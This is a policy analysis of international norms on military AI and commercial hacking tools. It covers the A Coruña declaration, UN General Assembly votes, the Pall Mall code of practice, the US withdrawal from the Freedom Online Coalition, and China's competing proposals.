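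The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing governments, ten more than at the summit. They include Norway, Pakistan and the Philippines, none of which had endorsed the American declaration by March 2024. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are not on the list. That fits what the delegates told Reuters, but Finland, Norway and Romania signed despite having similar worries.

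### The General Assembly resolution

In November 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, also brought a resolution to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It encouraged states to work on the opportunities and risks of military AI. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for it, and Russia and North Korea voted against it.

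A year later the sponsors asked for slightly more, a three-day meeting in Geneva where states could exchange views. The Dutch delegation said the sponsors had consulted other governments individually, in small groups and in open meetings, according to a United Nations transcript. This time the United States voted no, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The committee still approved the text by 166 to 5 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly then approved it by 167 to 5, with the same five states against, according to United Nations records. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

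The United States' *Explanation of vote* says the resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralized control" over AI and over American troops, and that any UN attempt to settle how AI develops would violate countries' sovereignty and slow innovation. It also says the United States would welcome talks with other countries outside the UN. Three months later, the United States declined to sign the text produced by REAIM, which was a forum of that kind.

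The resolution set up a meeting and, like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, was not binding, so it could not control anyone. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process was heading, and the sponsors have asked for a little more each year. The 2024 resolution led to a report by the secretary-general, the 2025 one led to the meeting in Geneva, and the 2026 one includes a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. These steps are still some way from a global regime, and each has needed another vote.

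The United States stayed away from the UN meeting on military AI held from 15 to 17 June 2026, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Participants discussed options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. By attending, American officials could have made their own case against such measures and described how they use Maven, which few other governments know much about.

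*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the committee approved the third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour. The article does not report how the United States voted, but support was six votes higher than in 2024, when the United States voted in favour.

These totals are weak evidence of how many governments would accept limits on their own forces. On the day in 2025 that the committee voted 166 to 5 for the meeting, it also voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution, which called on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, passed by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

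### The code of practice on hacking tools

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with what they call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. The American joint statement of 2023 covered only spyware. Debargue and Bean note that the British and French term also includes companies that rent out malicious software, sell access to hacked computers, or hack for a fee.

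The UK government's *Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* followed in April 2025. It is voluntary and groups its advice under accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Under the code, a government that hacks suspects' phones should do so only for lawful purposes, such as investigating serious crime, record who authorised each use, and let a court or another independent body review it. It should also consider whether a company respects human rights before choosing it as a supplier, and have a process for deciding what to do about software flaws it discovers.

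The code also advises governments to look for ways to deter people who learned to hack in government service from selling those skills for irresponsible work, without stopping them from working in ordinary cybersecurity. The American statement has no commitment on this.

| | US-led joint statement (2023) | Pall Mall code (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Commercial spyware | All commercial hacking tools and services |
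| Supporting states | 22 by late 2024 | 27 by October 2025 |
| Greece, Hungary and Italy | Absent | Support it |
| Israel and India | Absent | Absent |
| Exports | Prevent sales to users likely to hack people maliciously | Limit sales to a specific user and a defined lawful purpose |
| Victims | No commitment on redress | Access to remedies where necessary; advice for people at high risk |

Much of the code is tentative. Of its 47 practices, 17 consist only of exploring opportunities to do something, such as excluding irresponsible companies from government contracts. A state could explore all 17 opportunities without acting on any and still say it supports the code.

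The code's supporters include Greece, Hungary and Italy, which the American coalition had left out. Including them extends the code to more of the places where the trade happens, but it also risks whitewashing abuse, which American officials had tried to avoid. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether other supporters press these governments to change, which the code does not oblige them to do.

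The United States was not among the 21 states that supported the code at its launch on 4 April 2025, but it joined within three weeks. The Trump administration made this decision despite its general dislike of international commitments. It has since revived its immigration agency's contract with the spyware company Paragon and lifted some sanctions. Neither action clearly breaches the code, which allows governments to buy spyware and doesn't say when sanctions should end.

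There has been little visible progress since then. The most recent supporter in the UK government's record is Belgium, added in October 2025. The supporting states said they would review their progress regularly, but they do not appear to have published a review in 2026.

### Leaving 66 organisations

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. The order followed a review he had started in February 2025, and more withdrawals may come, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2026). The list included the Freedom Online Coalition, which had published the principles on government surveillance while the United States chaired it in 2023. The United States completed its withdrawal from the coalition with a letter of 10 February.

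The administration called all 66 "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful", captured by hostile interests, or a threat to American sovereignty, as quoted in Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*. It did not say which of these reasons applied to the coalition.

Redundancy is the most defensible of these arguments. By 2025 the United States had signed up to the coalition's principles, the joint statement on spyware, the code of conduct on exports and the Pall Mall code, and many of the same governments had joined several of these. An official could reasonably ask whether all four were needed. The sovereignty argument is much weaker, because the coalition's statements aren't binding and it makes decisions by consensus, so it could not have adopted anything over American objections.

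Just Security suggests that the real motives were the administration's general retreat from human rights bodies and its belief that work against disinformation targets conservatives. It also points out that the coalition opposes online censorship, which the administration says it opposes too.

Critics disagree about how much damage the US exit from the Freedom Online Coalition will do. In *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, Komaitis (2026) expects the coalition to survive because it has a support staff, a rotating chair and more than 40 members. It might even benefit from being less exposed to American politics. But Komaitis thinks its statements will carry less weight without a member that can back them with trade, aid and military power. The coalition said it regretted the withdrawal and would welcome the United States back.

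Linzer and Bhatia (2026) are more worried. In *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation*, they note that the United States also decided to leave the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on law and democracy that has called for stricter rules on spyware. They expect Americans to suffer as a result, because foreign governments can use spyware on people travelling abroad or living in the United States.

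### Whether norms need a powerful sponsor

Linzer and Bhatia argue that authoritarian governments gain influence when the United States is absent. Their best example is the UN Cybercrime Convention, which Russia proposed in 2017 and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Rights groups feared that governments would use the treaty to punish dissent, and the final text disappointed them. But Linzer and Bhatia say it would have been worse if the United States and its allies had not bargained against Russia's version.

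That example is about a binding treaty, where a large team of skilled negotiators can win or lose individual clauses. Voluntary norms seem to depend less on any one country. Votes for the General Assembly resolution did not fall when it lost American support. The Pall Mall code had 21 supporters before the United States joined. Support for REAIM did fall, but its text had also become more demanding.

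American support matters more when a norm needs penalties behind it. The Pall Mall code's suggested practices include travel bans and financial restrictions on people who profit from the misuse of hacking tools. Britain and France can impose these, but a company shut out of London or Paris can often do business elsewhere. Few companies can manage without dollars or American technology. If the United States stops using these penalties, the other 26 supporters would have to act together to have a similar effect. The code calls on them to explore doing this.

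Another view is that a sponsor does more harm by exempting itself from a norm than by abandoning it. American diplomats have called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI while voting against a discussion of it, which invites other governments to claim that their own standards are good enough. There is little sign so far that many have followed. Apart from Russia and North Korea, which had opposed the resolution from the start, only Israel and Burundi joined the United States in voting against it in 2025, and neither is a NATO ally.

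The effect on norms for hacking tools would be harder to detect. A government that wants to buy spyware from a company with a bad record can now point to American purchases, but it need not do so publicly. The harm would probably appear as inaction, such as a code of practice that nobody reviews, which could also have other causes.

### What middle powers can do alone

The Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Britain and France have shown they can organise summits, write texts and win votes. Countries outside the usual Western group have helped them. Kenya, for example, hosted African consultations on military AI in 2024 and 2025, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). Microsoft and Hitachi's American subsidiary helped UNIDIR and the UN human rights office write voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, so American companies can take part in this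 work even when their government doesn't.

Middle powers lack the experience of a military that uses AI on a large scale, and their own promises don't cover the militaries that have it. But they may have some influence as customers. The A Coruña text encourages governments to put testing requirements into their purchasing rules. If the 45 endorsing states all demanded audit trails from suppliers, American companies selling to them would have to provide audit trails, and might then include them in the versions they sell to the Pentagon. This is only a possibility, and it would require those states to write the provisions of a voluntary text into their contracts.

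Other governments also have to decide where to put their effort. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that REAIM had reached an "inflection point" because the UN was now holding its own talks on the same subject. The UN talks include nearly every country, but Russia can argue against each proposal. REAIM can be more ambitious because it has fewer members. Small governments may struggle to staff both, especially with the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons continuing until 2028.

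### China's proposals

Many critics expect China to take the place the United States has left. Komaitis argues that China will redefine terms such as "internet freedom" to suit governments that want control. China has presented itself as a responsible power on military AI. According to Geopolitechs, its delegation in A Coruña said that countries should stop pursuing "absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control, and let the UN play its proper role.

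China's detailed proposals are less demanding. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China suggested banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, as most readers have assumed, the ban would not cover a sentry gun with an off switch. Most treaty supporters want a much wider ban, and China's version has not become the basis of the talks.

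China has had more success with proposals about access to technology. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use civilian AI. China's ambassador used the occasion to criticise American limits on investment in Chinese technology, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

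Another Chinese resolution, on the peaceful use of technology, is aimed more directly at export controls. More than 50 states voted against it when the Assembly first adopted it in 2021. It passed again in December 2026. *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that China's foreign ministry said this showed that building technological barriers was unpopular. If more governments come to see export controls as unfair, the United States will find it harder to recruit partners for controls on surveillance technology.

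China's preference for the UN also divides other states. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft. Less than a month earlier, the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI had won 171 votes. The subjects differ, but the comparison suggests that texts proposed by middle powers can win broader support than texts that Western governments distrust.

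So far China has not taken over any of the efforts described here. It declined to sign in A Coruña, it does not lead the resolution on military AI, and it does not support the Pall Mall code.

### The cost of restraint without China and Russia

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In such a dilemma, each side would rather both held back than both went ahead, but each is better off going ahead whatever the other does, so both do. He said that Russia and China were moving very fast, and concluded that the Netherlands should develop military AI and keep working on its responsible use.

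An American official might instead conclude that if the Netherlands spends an extra year testing a drone and Russia doesn't, Russian troops will get their drone first. On this view, the delay could lead to Dutch or Ukrainian deaths and would not protect anyone from the Russian drone.

How serious this is depends on what a norm would have countries do. A ban on weapons that select people as targets would put a country at a disadvantage if its enemy ignored the ban. Most of the measures in the A Coruña text are ones that a competent army should want anyway, since a drone that nobody has tested against jamming may fail, and an officer who doesn't know the limits of targeting software may waste missiles on decoys. Following the text takes time and money and means giving up some secrecy, though governments can still keep their secrets under it. The General Assembly resolution is even less of a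 burden, because a country can attend a three-day meeting without giving up a weapon.

Russian and Chinese intelligence services will keep using hacking tools regardless of the Pall Mall code, and so will American and British ones, since the code allows lawful spying for national security. A company that refuses to sell to an abusive police force may lose the contract to a competitor, often an Israeli, Indian or European one. For this trade, the absence of Israel and India from the code is therefore a bigger problem than that of China and Russia, and the United States has closer relations with Israel and India than most of the code's supporters do.
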